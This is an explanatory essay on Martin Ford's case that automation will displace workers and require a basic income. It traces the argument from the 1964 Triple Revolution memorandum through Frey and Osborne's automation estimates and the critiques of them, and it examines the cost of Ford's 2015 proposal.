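# Martin Ford's influence on the debate over automation and basic income

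## Ford's first case for replacing lost wages, 2009–2010

Martin Ford is a futurist and the founder of a Silicon Valley software firm. He has a degree in computer engineering from the University of Michigan and a business degree from the University of California, Los Angeles. He has published four books since 2009, the best known of which is *Rise of the Robots* (2015). He argues that machines will take over much of the paid work people now do, and that governments will have to provide another source of income for those who lose their jobs.

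A *basic income* is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no means test or work requirement. *Technological unemployment* is a lasting loss of work that occurs when machines replace labour faster than new jobs appear. John Maynard Keynes wrote about it under that name in 1930, though he expected the economy of his day to absorb the displaced workers. Most economists have doubted that technological unemployment can spread across a whole economy, and they call the belief that it can the *Luddite fallacy*, after the English machine-breakers of 1811. They argue that when a machine lets a firm make more with fewer people, its goods get cheaper. Customers then spend the money they save on other things, and the firms that receive it hire more staff. Some workers may lose out, but total employment holds up.

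### The Triple Revolution memorandum

Others had doubted this before Ford. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, academics and writers that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in March of that year. Its three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the text is about cybernation. The committee argued that Americans got their right to consume through their jobs, and that a displaced worker living on relief could buy very little. Firms therefore did not make the goods that worker would have bought, it said, and other workers lost their jobs in turn.

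The signatories thought this was already happening. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent through the early 1960s, and they estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, they attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. They asked the government to guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", to replace unemployment insurance and relief. Most of them also wanted public works, cheap housing and a large teacher training programme to ease the transition. A White House lawyer replied two weeks later, promising "thoughtful consideration".

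The prediction failed, at least on the committee's timetable. American unemployment averaged less than 4 per cent in every year from 1966 to 1969. This is an imperfect test, because the committee had warned that military spending was hiding the problem, and the Vietnam War then increased that spending considerably. But the large jump in productivity that cybernation should have produced did not happen either.

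### The tunnel

Ford wrote his own version, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (Ford, 2009), during the recession of 2008–09. He first asks the reader to assume that machines will someday do the jobs of perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of workers, ordinary people in ordinary jobs, and that those people will be unable to find other work. He defends this assumption later in the book.

He then describes a vast dark tunnel full of drifting points of light. The tunnel represents the world's mass market, and each light is a consumer whose brightness represents purchasing power. There are about a billion lights inside, most of them moderately bright and a few intensely bright. Some five billion poor people remain outside, too dim to enter. Panels cover the walls, each representing a business advertising its products. A sale occurs when a light touches a panel, which dims the light a little and brightens the panel.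 The firm then pays its employees, whose lights brighten elsewhere in the tunnel. Old panels go dark and new ones appear, but the total amount of light grows over time.

Next Ford starts to remove jobs, and the lights of the workers concerned dim or go out. At first the brightest lights get brighter, because firms save on wages and some of the savings go to owners and top managers. Then sales begin to slip because fewer lights are passing the panels. Ford illustrates this with a salesman who has an hour to sell $50 phones and can choose between a room containing Bill Gates and Warren Buffett and a room containing a thousand average people. The salesman would do better in the second room, because even a very rich person wouldn't buy forty phones. Firms can't return the machinery they have just bought, so they respond to falling sales by cutting more staff, including people they had thought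 essential, which removes more customers. Eventually the brightest lights fade too, because the people they represent had grown rich by selling to the crowd.

The *purchasing-power argument* is that automation removes the wages consumers use to buy what the economy produces. It rests on a conflict between what is good for one firm and what is good for all firms. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small share of the lost spending, because its former employees spent most of their wages at other firms.

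An example with invented numbers, not Ford's, shows the mismatch. Ten firms each employ ten workers and pay each worker $1,000 a month. The workers spend all they earn, evenly across the ten firms, and each firm's owner spends $2,000 a month in the same way. One firm then replaces half its workers with machines that cost nothing, while every owner keeps spending $2,000. Later the other nine firms also replace half their workers with such machines.

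| Per firm, per month (invented figures) | Sales | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $12,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| One firm automates: that firm | $11,500 | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| One firm automates: each of the other nine | $11,500 | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| All ten automate | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

The first firm more than triples its profit and the others lose a quarter of theirs, which gives them a strong reason to do the same. Once they have, each firm's profit is back to the original $2,000, its sales are 42 per cent lower, and fifty people are out of work. This result depends on the owners not spending what they save.

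Ford tests his argument against one historical case, the slave economy of the American South, which he treats as a crude forerunner of automation. Wealth there was concentrated and most people were poor, as in the darkening tunnel, yet the system lasted for two centuries. He attributes this to cotton exports and adds that the world as a whole has nobody to export to. This explanation weakens his argument in a way he does not seem to notice. If the planters could prosper by selling to people other than their own workforce, then producers need buyers with money, and in a closed economy those buyers could be other owners.

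Ford accepts that cheaper goods have so far raised demand and created jobs, as economists argue. He thinks this depends on machines being tools that make workers more productive and on the average worker being able to learn to use them, conditions that no longer hold once machines run themselves. It also depends on labour-intensive industries to employ displaced workers. In 2008 McDonald's had 400,000 employees and revenue of $59,000 per employee, while Google had 20,000 employees and revenue of more than $1 million per employee. Ford asks what happens when McDonald's begins to look like Google. Beyond some "tipping point", he argues, cheaper goods still raise demand, but firms meet it by buying more machines.

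Ford does not estimate where the point lies, though in 2009 he would have bet that the economy was close to it. He calls his idea a hypothesis that still lacks substantial support. If he was wrong, he expected to be wrong about the timing. After 1964, that defence is less reassuring than it sounds, because a forecaster who can always say he is early is hard to refute.

### Taxing the saving and paying people to study

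Ford writes that when a firm automates a job, part of the wage it saves goes to owners and managers as profit, and part goes to customers as lower prices. His remedy would recover the first part through higher taxes on business, capital gains and large incomes, and the second through a sales or value added tax.

Ford gives the example of a product that costs $100 a unit, of which $40 is wages for ordinary staff, $15 is existing taxes and $45 is everything else. Automation cuts the wages to $10, and better technology cuts the other costs to $35, so the unit now costs $60. He would add a tax of $30, equal to the lost wages, which brings the cost to $90. The business and its customers keep the remaining $10 of savings, so firms still have a reason to innovate. He admits that a consumption tax falls hardest on the poor, and that a direct tax on business would handicap firms with foreign competitors.

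Ford proposed to use the revenue to pay people unequal amounts depending on what they did, rather than to fund a basic income in the usual sense. He rejected roughly equal payments in return for doing nothing because he thought they would leave people with no reason to improve themselves and no hope of advancement. He saw a job as a set of incentives, and he wanted the state to rebuild those incentives once the work had gone. Education would count most, and Ford thought the state might pay people for reading books, with software setting the comprehension tests. People would also earn money for community work, journalism and environmentally careful behaviour. A "National Incentives Board", modelled on the Federal Reserve, would set the rates. Anyone who still had a job would keep their wages on top of these payments, and a job-sharing scheme would spread the remaining work during the transition.

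In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had called for an unqualified right to an income. Ford instead proposed paying people for good conduct. His scheme would give the government much more to do, since it would have to decide what a degree or a bicycle ride is worth and then check who had earned the payment. He saw some of the danger in this, and left payments for healthy living in a footnote because they would require so much personal information.

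### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist who took seriously the prospect of machines doing almost all jobs, attacked the economics of Ford's book in 2009. In the passage that Ford quotes in his reply, Hanson wrote that Ford's "mass-market theory of production is nothing like standard economic theory". Hanson argued that great inequality might be unjust and might threaten political stability, but it would not make the economy collapse, because producers could turn to making what the rich want. He added that if only capital and labour earn income, and labour's share falls, capital's share must rise by the same amount.

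Ford replied that cheaper goods would not be enough for people without wages, because many low earners would struggle to pay for housing and health care even if everything at Wal-Mart were free. He also took up Hanson's suggestion that machines might go from doing 25 to 75 per cent of jobs within four years. Ford imagined unemployment passing 15 and then 20 per cent, frightened households hoarding cash, and homeowners who expected to lose their jobs defaulting on their mortgages at the same time. Consumption and investment would both fall, he argued, and so would production, which is their sum if government and exports are left aside. He was concerned with total production, whatever the fractions. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but not that production had to fall.

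In the invented economy above, Ford and Hanson disagree about what each owner does with the extra $5,000 a month. If the owners spend all of it, sales return to $12,000 a firm, profits rise to $7,000, and the economy doesn't collapse, although fifty people still have no income. The firms would make fewer phones and more yachts. Ford's point about the billionaires and the phones is correct, but it concerns what the economy makes. Hanson has the stronger argument about how much it makes.

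Owners might also invest the money. Ford addressed this possibility on the forum LessWrong, where a critic had objected that owners would have to buy fuel and materials for their machines. He replied that steel bought by General Motors enters national output only when somebody buys the car, and that firms invest only when they expect people to buy the final product. He was right about the steel, but new machinery counts as investment, which is itself part of output, and the eventual buyers of the product could be few and rich. His claim also assumes that rich buyers will not want enough, which he asserts more than he shows.

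Falling prices are a third way out. If the ten firms cut their prices by 42 per cent, each could sell everything it used to make for the $7,000 that its customers still spend. The wages of workers who kept their jobs would buy about 70 per cent more, but the fifty who lost theirs would still have no wages to spend. In practice, prices and wages also adjust slowly, and falling prices make existing debts harder to repay, which is roughly what Ford feared about mortgages.

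Ford's argument is strongest if owners neither spend nor invest. Richer households save a larger share of their income, and firms put off investment in a panic, so a fast wave of automation could cause a serious slump. But that outcome depends on speed and confidence, and it is a weaker claim than the permanent decline in his tunnel thought experiment. Ford's tax plan also fits poorly with a permanent decline, because he can recapture the lost wages only if somebody still receives the money. These objections don't affect a simpler argument for his payments, which is that people without wages, shares or transfers have no claim on what the machines produce, however much it is. Ford touched on this argument but preferred to tell business owners that they would go under without their customers.

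### Reach, and what counts as influence

Ford published the book himself and, from early on, let readers download and share it for free. Ford (2025), in *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, says that it sold over 10,000 copies with almost no marketing budget. He lists a dozen news outlets that "mentioned, reviewed or excerpted" it, including *The Economist*, *The Washington Post* and *Der Spiegel*, but doesn't separate passing mentions from reviews. He also believes that the book's success helped persuade Basic Books to publish *Rise of the Robots*. In 2025 he released the text for free again, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how cheap capable AI was becoming.

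Sales and press notices show that people came across Ford's argument, but not whether it changed what they wrote or did. *Documented influence* requires an acknowledgement, citation, invitation or statement showing that someone used his work. An invitation is the weakest evidence, because people often invite speakers whose advice they do not take. Sharing Ford's view or publishing after him does not count. The endnotes to *The Lights in the Tunnel* cite Keynes and Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) but not the 1964 memorandum, although its reasoning is close to Ford's. Since Ford could arrive at the committee's argument without citing it, later writers, such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), could have made an argument like his without having read him.

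## Academic research and other popular books on automation, 2011–2014

In 2009, Ford complained that most economists found lasting mass unemployment from technology "almost unthinkable". He hoped they would take notice if enough people began to discuss it. Two years later, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management, published *Race Against the Machine*, a short e-book about the same worry. They had planned a cheerful book called *The Digital Frontier*. McAfee told *The New York Times* that they changed course because American employment had failed to recover and they wanted to know whether technology was the reason, according to an excerpt in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment*.

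### The argument of *Race Against the Machine*

American unemployment rose by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) pointed out in *Race Against The Machine*, a summary of their e-book, that other measures of business health recovered quickly afterwards. By 2010 investment in equipment and software was at 95 per cent of its historical peak and layoffs had fallen to their usual level, but firms were hiring very few people.

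Some analysts blamed weak demand and others blamed a slowdown in innovation. A third explanation was the "end of work", named after Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book. Hardly anyone in the mainstream discussion took it seriously, because American unemployment had stayed low for most of the years since. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted to bring a milder version into that discussion. They argued that innovation had sped up too much for many workers' skills and many institutions to keep pace.

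Brynjolfsson and McAfee base their case for the speed-up on an old story about the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about four billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. By the end he owes 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 grains, a pile bigger than Mount Everest. Computing power had also been doubling at regular intervals, and they thought businesses were now entering the second half of the board. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given driving in traffic as an example of a task computers could not take over. Google announced its self-driving cars six years later.

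Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought that technology was raising total wealth but spreading it unevenly, with large gains for "superstars" and probably a lower *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. They thought people still had the advantage in physical work, creativity and general problem solving, so they recommended racing with machines instead of against them. They wanted entrepreneurs to invent businesses that combine mid-skilled workers with cheap technology. They also wanted the United States to invest in education, since it had dropped from first to tenth in the share of its citizens with a college degree.

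Their interpretation of the recovery has held up poorly. American unemployment fell below 4 per cent in 2018, as one would expect if weak demand had been the main problem. Their claim about wages and inequality does not depend on that episode and has held up better.

### Education, new work and basic income

Two years earlier, Ford had also wondered whether technology was an unnoticed reason the recession was so severe. He and the MIT authors disagreed about what would happen to displaced workers.

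Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected new kinds of work. They argued that every digital product becomes a building block for the next one, so entrepreneurs will never run out of new combinations to try. Ford thought that a new job might require training beyond the reach of an average worker, or that "maybe the new job just gets automated right away". The argument about combinations is a good reason to expect new products, but it doesn't show that people would be the ones making them, which Ford doubted. But Ford began by assuming that displaced workers would find no other work, and the historical record was evidence against that assumption.

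Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw education as the way back into paid work, and they particularly recommended teaching leadership, team building and creativity. Ford proposed paying people to study whether or not they got a job afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, both at MIT, expanded their argument in *The Second Machine Age*, which W. W. Norton published in 2014. A review on Portside described the book as largely a reprise of their e-book and more optimistic than rival accounts. The book also discussed basic income, which is absent from the remedies in their 2012 summary. Brynjolfsson and McAfee preferred a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low incomes a fraction of the gap between their earnings and a set threshold. The payment shrinks by less than earnings grow, so working still raises a person's income. They wanted to keep people in work because they thought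 jobs provide structure and self-respect as well as money. Ford shared this concern about idleness, but he expected the jobs to disappear.

### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 per cent

Ford had written that the exact share of jobs lost in his thought experiment didn't matter. At Oxford, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne tried to calculate such a share. *The Future of Employment* (2013) gives their *occupation-based estimate*, a forecast that treats a whole occupation as automatable or not.

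Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the work people do in each occupation. Its 2010 version had 903 entries. They merged some of these to match official employment figures and dropped others for lack of data, which left 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most sure about. They judged from each job description whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Physicians, lawyers, clergy and fashion designers all got a 0.

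To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, they needed to know what makes a job hard to automate. They identified three bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots can find their way around a warehouse by reading bar codes on the floor, but they struggle in a cluttered home or with irregular objects.
- **Creative intelligence.** A program can easily generate something new. It is much harder to state what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to put it into code.
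- **Social intelligence.** Negotiation, persuasion and care rely on common sense that people have but find difficult to spell out.

Nine O*NET scores measured these bottlenecks: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb ranks low and open-heart surgery ranks high.

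The last step was a classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It estimates a hidden "automatability" value *f* from an occupation's nine scores and converts this into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>)

If *f* is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if *f* is 2, it is about 0.88. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, which assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values of *f* but doesn't require the relationship to follow a straight line. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its probability moves towards 0.5.

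Frey and Osborne tested the classifier on a hundred random splits of the 70 labelled occupations, each time training it on half and having it predict the other half. Its average score was 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Researchers had judged which occupations were automatable, so the test showed only that their judgments followed a consistent pattern in the O*NET data. If they had all misjudged the same kind of job, the classifier would reproduce the error and still score well.

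Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. These occupations accounted for 47 per cent of American employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 per cent of employment fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent below 0.3. Most transport, office support and factory work was in the high-risk group, as were cashiers and telemarketers. Recreational therapists had the lowest probability, at 0.0028. Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation, then a plateau while engineers worked on machines' dexterity. A second wave would depend on progress in creative and social intelligence.

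Frey and Osborne found that the probability of automation fell as wages and education rose, and they advised workers to acquire creative and social skills. Ford had been less confident that education would protect workers. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* he judged a radiologist's job easier to automate than a housekeeper's, since it consists of analysing images and needs no robot. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 0.0042 for physicians and surgeons and 0.69 for maids and housekeepers.

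### What the number does not mean

In their Oxford study, Frey and Osborne examined what machines could technically do. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance, which also affect whether a firm buys a machine. Their 47 per cent figure is commonly misread as a forecast. *When Robots Run the Show*, Truthdig's review of Ford's 2015 book, cited an analysis as predicting that machines will do up to 47 per cent of American jobs within two decades.

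Frey and Osborne also took the occupations of 2010 as given and ignored any jobs that cheaper goods or new industries might create. Unemployment would therefore not have to reach 47 per cent even if machines took all of the 65 million jobs. The estimate does not address whether new work appears fast enough, which was the question that divided Ford from the economists.

The 47 per cent figure also depends on the cut-off for high risk. Housekeepers scored 0.69, just below it, and a cut-off of 0.68 would have added all of them to the total. Some individual results also look odd. Travel agents scored 0.099, among the safer occupations, years after customers had started to book their own flights online.

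Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for the misreading. They wrote in their abstract that 47 per cent of employment "is at risk". They also suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two" and said that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. Most people who read the number in a newspaper would not have seen the section on limitations.

### Task-based estimates and later revisions

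Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published the best-known reply in a 2016 working paper for the OECD. They made a *task-based estimate*, which uses the separate tasks within each job, because people with the same job title often do different work. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only about a quarter of those clerks said their jobs involved neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

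Arntz and her colleagues matched the Oxford probabilities of automation to American workers in an international skills survey and estimated how the probabilities varied with the tasks those workers reported. They then applied the result to workers in other countries. Across 21 OECD countries, an average of 9 per cent of jobs had a probability above 70 per cent. The figure for the United States was also 9 per cent, about a fifth of the Oxford estimate.

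The lower number is more believable as an estimate of how many jobs could disappear entirely, but it relies on the Oxford experts' judgements about technology, so it isn't independent evidence. The method also tends to pull predictions towards the middle of the range, so fewer cross a high threshold. A clerk who now talks to colleagues may not need to once the firm reorganises the work. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also working for the OECD, used more detailed occupational data for 32 countries and estimated that 14 per cent of jobs had a risk of automation above 70 per cent. Another 32 per cent had a risk between 50 and 70 per cent, which they took to mean large changes in the job.

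Frey and Osborne replied in 2018 that they had never predicted an employment apocalypse. They objected that Arntz and her colleagues had let workers' characteristics, such as education, influence the estimate, even though a taxi driver's degree does not affect whether a machine can drive the taxi.

Frey and Osborne revised their view more substantially in 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived. Their original classifier had estimated the probability of automation at 0.038 for writers and 0.042 for application software developers, but language models could now do a good deal of both kinds of work. Frey and Osborne accepted that the creative and social bottlenecks to automation had weakened, at least for remote work, and argued that dealing with people in person would become more valuable. They expected AI to help less skilled workers enter many fields, which could push down pay without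 eliminating the jobs. In 2025, Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that employment of translators had grown more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more.

### Citations between Ford and the researchers

In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee name Ford's first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, alongside Rifkin, Keynes and the economist Wassily Leontief as making the end-of-work argument. Ford's documented influence on them is limited. They used him as an example of a position they found too pessimistic, and McAfee mentions the job figures, but not Ford, when explaining why they changed their plans.

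The Oxford paper has no such link. Frey and Osborne cite Brynjolfsson and McAfee repeatedly, mostly for examples of what computers had learned to do, and take their motivation from Keynes. Their reference list includes a paper by Robin Hanson, who criticized Ford in 2009, but nothing by Ford or Rifkin. They don't thank Ford in the paper either.

There is more evidence of Ford responding to these works than of the reverse. In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) supports his forecast with the Oxford estimate, whereas in 2009 he had offered a thought experiment. He also discusses, and doubts, the idea that people can prosper by working alongside machines. Brynjolfsson later endorsed *Rule of the Robots* (2021), commending a "tradition of clear insights and observations" in advance praise published by Ford. The endorsement shows regard for Ford but is not evidence of where Brynjolfsson's own ideas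 came from.

### Ford and the other popular writers

Rifkin, a social theorist, had argued in 1995 that software was bringing a nearly workerless world closer. He wanted a shorter working week and a "social wage" for people who did community work. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, imagined in a 2003 series of essays that robots would put half of American workers out of a job by 2055. He proposed paying every citizen $25,000 a year, partly to keep consumers spending.

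Three later authors wrote for the same audience. Federico Pistono, an Italian activist, published *Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK* in 2012. Much of the book is advice on living well with less income. Jerry Kaplan, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, proposed in *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015) that workers borrow against their future wages to pay for retraining, and that the government encourage wider ownership of shares. The economist Daniel Susskind argued in *A World Without Work* (2020) that machines would take over one task after another, and recommended a basic income with conditions.

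| Author | Cause of job loss | Time horizon | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkin (1995) | Computers in every sector | Already under way | Shorter week, pay for community work |
| Brain (2003) | Capable general-purpose robots | Half of workers jobless by 2055 | $25,000 a year for every citizen |
| Ford (2009) | Machines that do routine work unaided | "Many years or decades" | Income that varies with study and conduct |
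| Pistono (2012) | Rapidly improving software and robots | Coming decades | Lower living costs, self-education |
| Kaplan (2015) | Learning software and robots, owned by few | Coming decades | Training loans, wider share ownership |
| Susskind (2020) | Machines taking over task after task | Gradual, over this century | Conditional basic income |

Ford's time horizon varied with the claim. In 2009 he expected machines to approach people's ability at specialised routine work "within a decade or two". In 2015 he told *Business Insider* that no job was certain to be safe "50 years and beyond", a remark that appears in the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015). The two statements are compatible, but the later one commits him to little.

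Very little in Ford's diagnosis was new. Rifkin had predicted the loss of work, the Triple Revolution committee had made the purchasing-power argument in 1964, and Brain had connected automation with an unconditional payment. A reviewer for Technology and Society noted that *Rise of the Robots* echoes earlier writers on automation, such as Norbert Wiener and John Diebold, but refers to few of them. Even payment for community work has a precedent in Rifkin, whom Ford had cited.

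Ford's more original contribution in 2009 was his remedy, a tax that would recapture the wages firms had saved and an income that would rise with a person's education. Susskind's conditional payment of 2020 resembles it in some ways, but Susskind attached conditions mainly to preserve solidarity between those who work and those who don't, while Ford wanted to preserve ambition.

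## Rise of the Robots and its case for a basic income, 2015

Ford could not find a publisher for *The Lights in the Tunnel* in 2009, when people thought the subject was "kind of crazy", as he recalled in an interview, *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job* (O'Brien, 2015). Basic Books published *Rise of the Robots* in May 2015. In it, Ford keeps the purchasing-power argument but relies much more on economic statistics and reports of new machines, and he estimates the cost of his basic income.

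### From tools to workers

Ford repeats his 2009 point that machines are ceasing to be tools and "turning into workers". He thinks better tools raised American workers' pay until about 1973. Earlier waves of automation hit one sector at a time, so farmhands could move to factories and factory workers to services. Computers affect every sector at once, and new industries use them from the start. Blockbuster, a video rental chain, had about 9,000 shops and 60,000 employees at its peak, roughly seven per shop. Redbox, which rents films from vending machines, covered a region around Chicago with about seven people.

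Ford describes the jobs at risk as "predictable" rather than "routine", the word forecasters tend to use. He argues that if another person could learn a job by studying a detailed record of everything its holder has done, an algorithm could probably learn it too, and firms are already collecting such records. Radiologists train for at least thirteen years after high school, yet Ford finds it easy to imagine machines doing almost all of their work in the "not too distant future". He expects entry-level jobs to suffer early.

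Ford's test alone would count too many jobs as vulnerable to automation. Hospitals keep detailed records of what nurses do, but Ford told O'Brien that nurses and most doctors were fairly safe, because a robot that could move around and deal with patients was still science fiction. To be vulnerable, a job must therefore be predictable and also require little dexterity or personal contact, a condition similar to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks to automation.

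Ford also rejects the usual advice to get more education. The Los Angeles Times' review, *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future*, quotes him comparing skilled work to a pyramid with "only so much room at the top", where a degree can help one person climb past another without creating more places. American college graduates earned over 80 per cent more per hour than high school graduates in 2012, but Ford attributes much of that gap to how badly people without degrees were doing.

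### The seven deadly trends

Ford lists seven trends in the American economy and argues that together they point to information technology as a cause. Most of the trends have other plausible causes.

| Trend | Ford's main figures | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stagnant wages | Typical pay of $767 a week in 1973 and $664 in 2013, after inflation; productivity up 107% | Weaker unions, low minimum wage, shorter hours |
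| 2. Falling labour share, rising profits | Labour's share down from about 65% to 58% of national income | Trade, market power of large firms |
| 3. Fewer people in the labour force | Ages 25–54: 84.5% in 2000, just over 81% in 2013 | Recession, disability benefits |
| 4. Weak job creation and slow recoveries | No net new jobs in the 2000s; six and a half years to recover from the 2007–09 recession | Financial crisis, Chinese imports |
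| 5. Soaring inequality | Top 1% took 95% of income gains, 2009–2012 | Tax cuts, growth of finance |
| 6. Struggling graduates | Young bachelor's graduates' incomes down nearly 15%, 2000–2010 | Two recessions, more graduates |
| 7. Polarisation and part-time work | Four mid-range job groups down from 57.3% of workers in 1979 to 45.7% in 2009 | Offshoring, weak demand |

The most striking figure, a 13 per cent fall in wages, needs the most care. It measures weekly pay, and these workers' average week shrank from about 37 hours to under 34 over the same period, so their hourly pay fell by only about 5 per cent. Ford concedes in a footnote that the gap between pay and productivity narrows significantly if one uses the same measure of inflation for both, though he thinks that method understates the price rises workers face. Even so, a 5 per cent fall over forty years of rising productivity is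 a poor result for workers.

The jobs figure depends on its start and end dates, because the decade began in a boom and finished just after a financial crisis. Ford allows for this by showing that employment had grown by only 5.8 per cent by the end of 2007, which still put the decade on course to be the worst for job growth since the Second World War.

Ford considers three rival explanations. He argues that trade can't explain four decades of flat wages because most Americans work in services that can't be imported, and Chinese goods accounted for less than 3 per cent of consumer spending. This is persuasive about wages in general but less so about the missing jobs, since Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition led to the loss of 2 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011.

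Finance grew from 2.8 per cent of the economy in 1950 to 8.7 per cent in 2011. Ford accepts that this increased inequality, but he points out that modern finance depends on computers. He concedes a larger role to politics. Union membership in the private sector fell from over a third of workers to about 7 per cent, while the government cut taxes on the rich. But he notes that inequality also rose in Canada, where unions stayed strong. Khosla (2016), in *Book Review*, thought Ford still gave too little weight to weaker overtime rules and the low minimum wage.

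Ford's best evidence comes from outside the United States. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a significant fall in labour's share in 38 of 56 countries, including China, and attributed it to cheaper capital goods, often a result of better computers. National politics can't easily explain a change so widespread. Autor also named the automation of routine work as the main cause of polarisation. But if machines were replacing workers quickly across the economy, output per hour should have risen fast. Instead, American productivity growth slowed sharply after about 2005. Ford concludes cautiously that technology played a significant, "though not necessarily dominant", part in the trends. He bases his forecast mainly on how fast computers were improving.

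### What the basic income would cost

In the book's final chapter, Ford proposes a basic income of $10,000 a year for every American aged 21 to 65, and for older people without Social Security or a pension (Ford, 2017; Lithuanian edition, *Robotų era*). Roughly 200 million people would qualify, so the payments would cost about $2 trillion a year. He would close many programmes for the poor, such as food stamps, welfare, housing assistance and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. He estimates that this could save up to $1 trillion.

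| Per year | Ford's estimate | Counting only the four programmes above |
|---|---|---|
| Payments: 200 million × $10,000 | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Savings from closed programmes | $1 trillion | About $0.2 trillion |
| New revenue needed | $1 trillion | About $1.8 trillion |

The second column shows a weakness in the plan. The four programmes cost somewhat over $200 billion a year at the time. Estimates that approach $1 trillion usually include Medicaid, which provides health insurance for the poor, and $10,000 in cash is a bad substitute for that. A single parent who lost food stamps, the tax credit and a housing voucher could also end up poorer, because the plan pays nothing for children.

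Even on Ford's own figures, the plan would have required about a third more federal revenue than the government collected in 2014. He suggested new tax brackets for the very rich, a carbon tax and a value added tax, among other measures. He expected to recover part of the cost by taxing the payments, and hoped that extra spending by poorer households would raise growth and tax receipts.

The gross cost exaggerates the burden in one respect, because many people would pay for their own benefit. Suppose the government gives everyone $10,000 and adds a 20 per cent tax on all earnings. Someone who earns nothing gains $10,000, someone on $20,000 gains $6,000, and someone on $50,000 gains nothing, because the tax cancels the payment. The government could get the same result by paying only people who earn less than $50,000, reducing their benefit by 20 cents for each dollar they earn, and taxing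 only earnings above that level. Econlib's *The hardest problem in public policy* makes the general point that two such schemes can leave everyone equally well off with the same incentives, although one collects far more tax on paper. The article still favours quoting the larger figure, because high tax rates discourage work under either scheme.

Ford wants a basic income to preserve the incentive to work. If a payment shrinks quickly as earnings rise, the recipient keeps little of each extra dollar and may stop trying to earn more. He gives the example of people on disability benefits, who risk losing their income and medical cover if they look for a job, so hardly any return to work. He would therefore reduce the payment only for people with fairly high incomes. Another option would be to base the reduction on "passive" income, such as pensions and investment returns, and ignore wages unless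 they were very high. He also wants to start with a low payment and raise it gradually while watching how many people stop working.

Ford thought the problem would correct itself if the payment turned out too generous. Either machines would fill the vacant jobs, or a shortage of workers would push up prices until the payment bought less and people went back to work. He therefore warned against linking the payment to inflation. Letting inflation erode the payment would protect the economy at the expense of people who had no other income and couldn't find a job.

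### School, Hayek and risk

Ford dropped most of the elaborate rewards he had proposed in 2009, after readers complained about a "nanny state". He kept a higher payment for people who finish high school or pass an equivalent exam, because he feared that struggling pupils would drop out if they knew the money was coming anyway. He still liked the idea of paying more to people who volunteer in their communities or on environmental projects. The revised plan would be much simpler to run than his National Incentives Board, but it would pay less to people who had already done badly at school.

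To win over conservatives, Ford cited the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, who supported a guaranteed minimum income. Ford told O'Brien that basic income was "much more of a free market idea" than a large welfare bureaucracy, since people could spend the money as they wished. Hayek's view only partly supports Ford's, because Hayek wanted a minimum income for people who could not earn enough to live on, while a basic income would go to every adult, including those who choose not to work.

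Ford found another argument aimed at conservatives in a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that car safety rules had not reduced road deaths because drivers responded by taking more risks. Opponents of regulation often cite this "Peltzman effect". Ford uses the same reasoning to argue that if safer cars encourage reckless driving, a guaranteed income should encourage people to leave secure jobs and start businesses. A reviewer for the Citizen's Income Trust, a British group that studies basic income, thought this argument would appeal to business readers.

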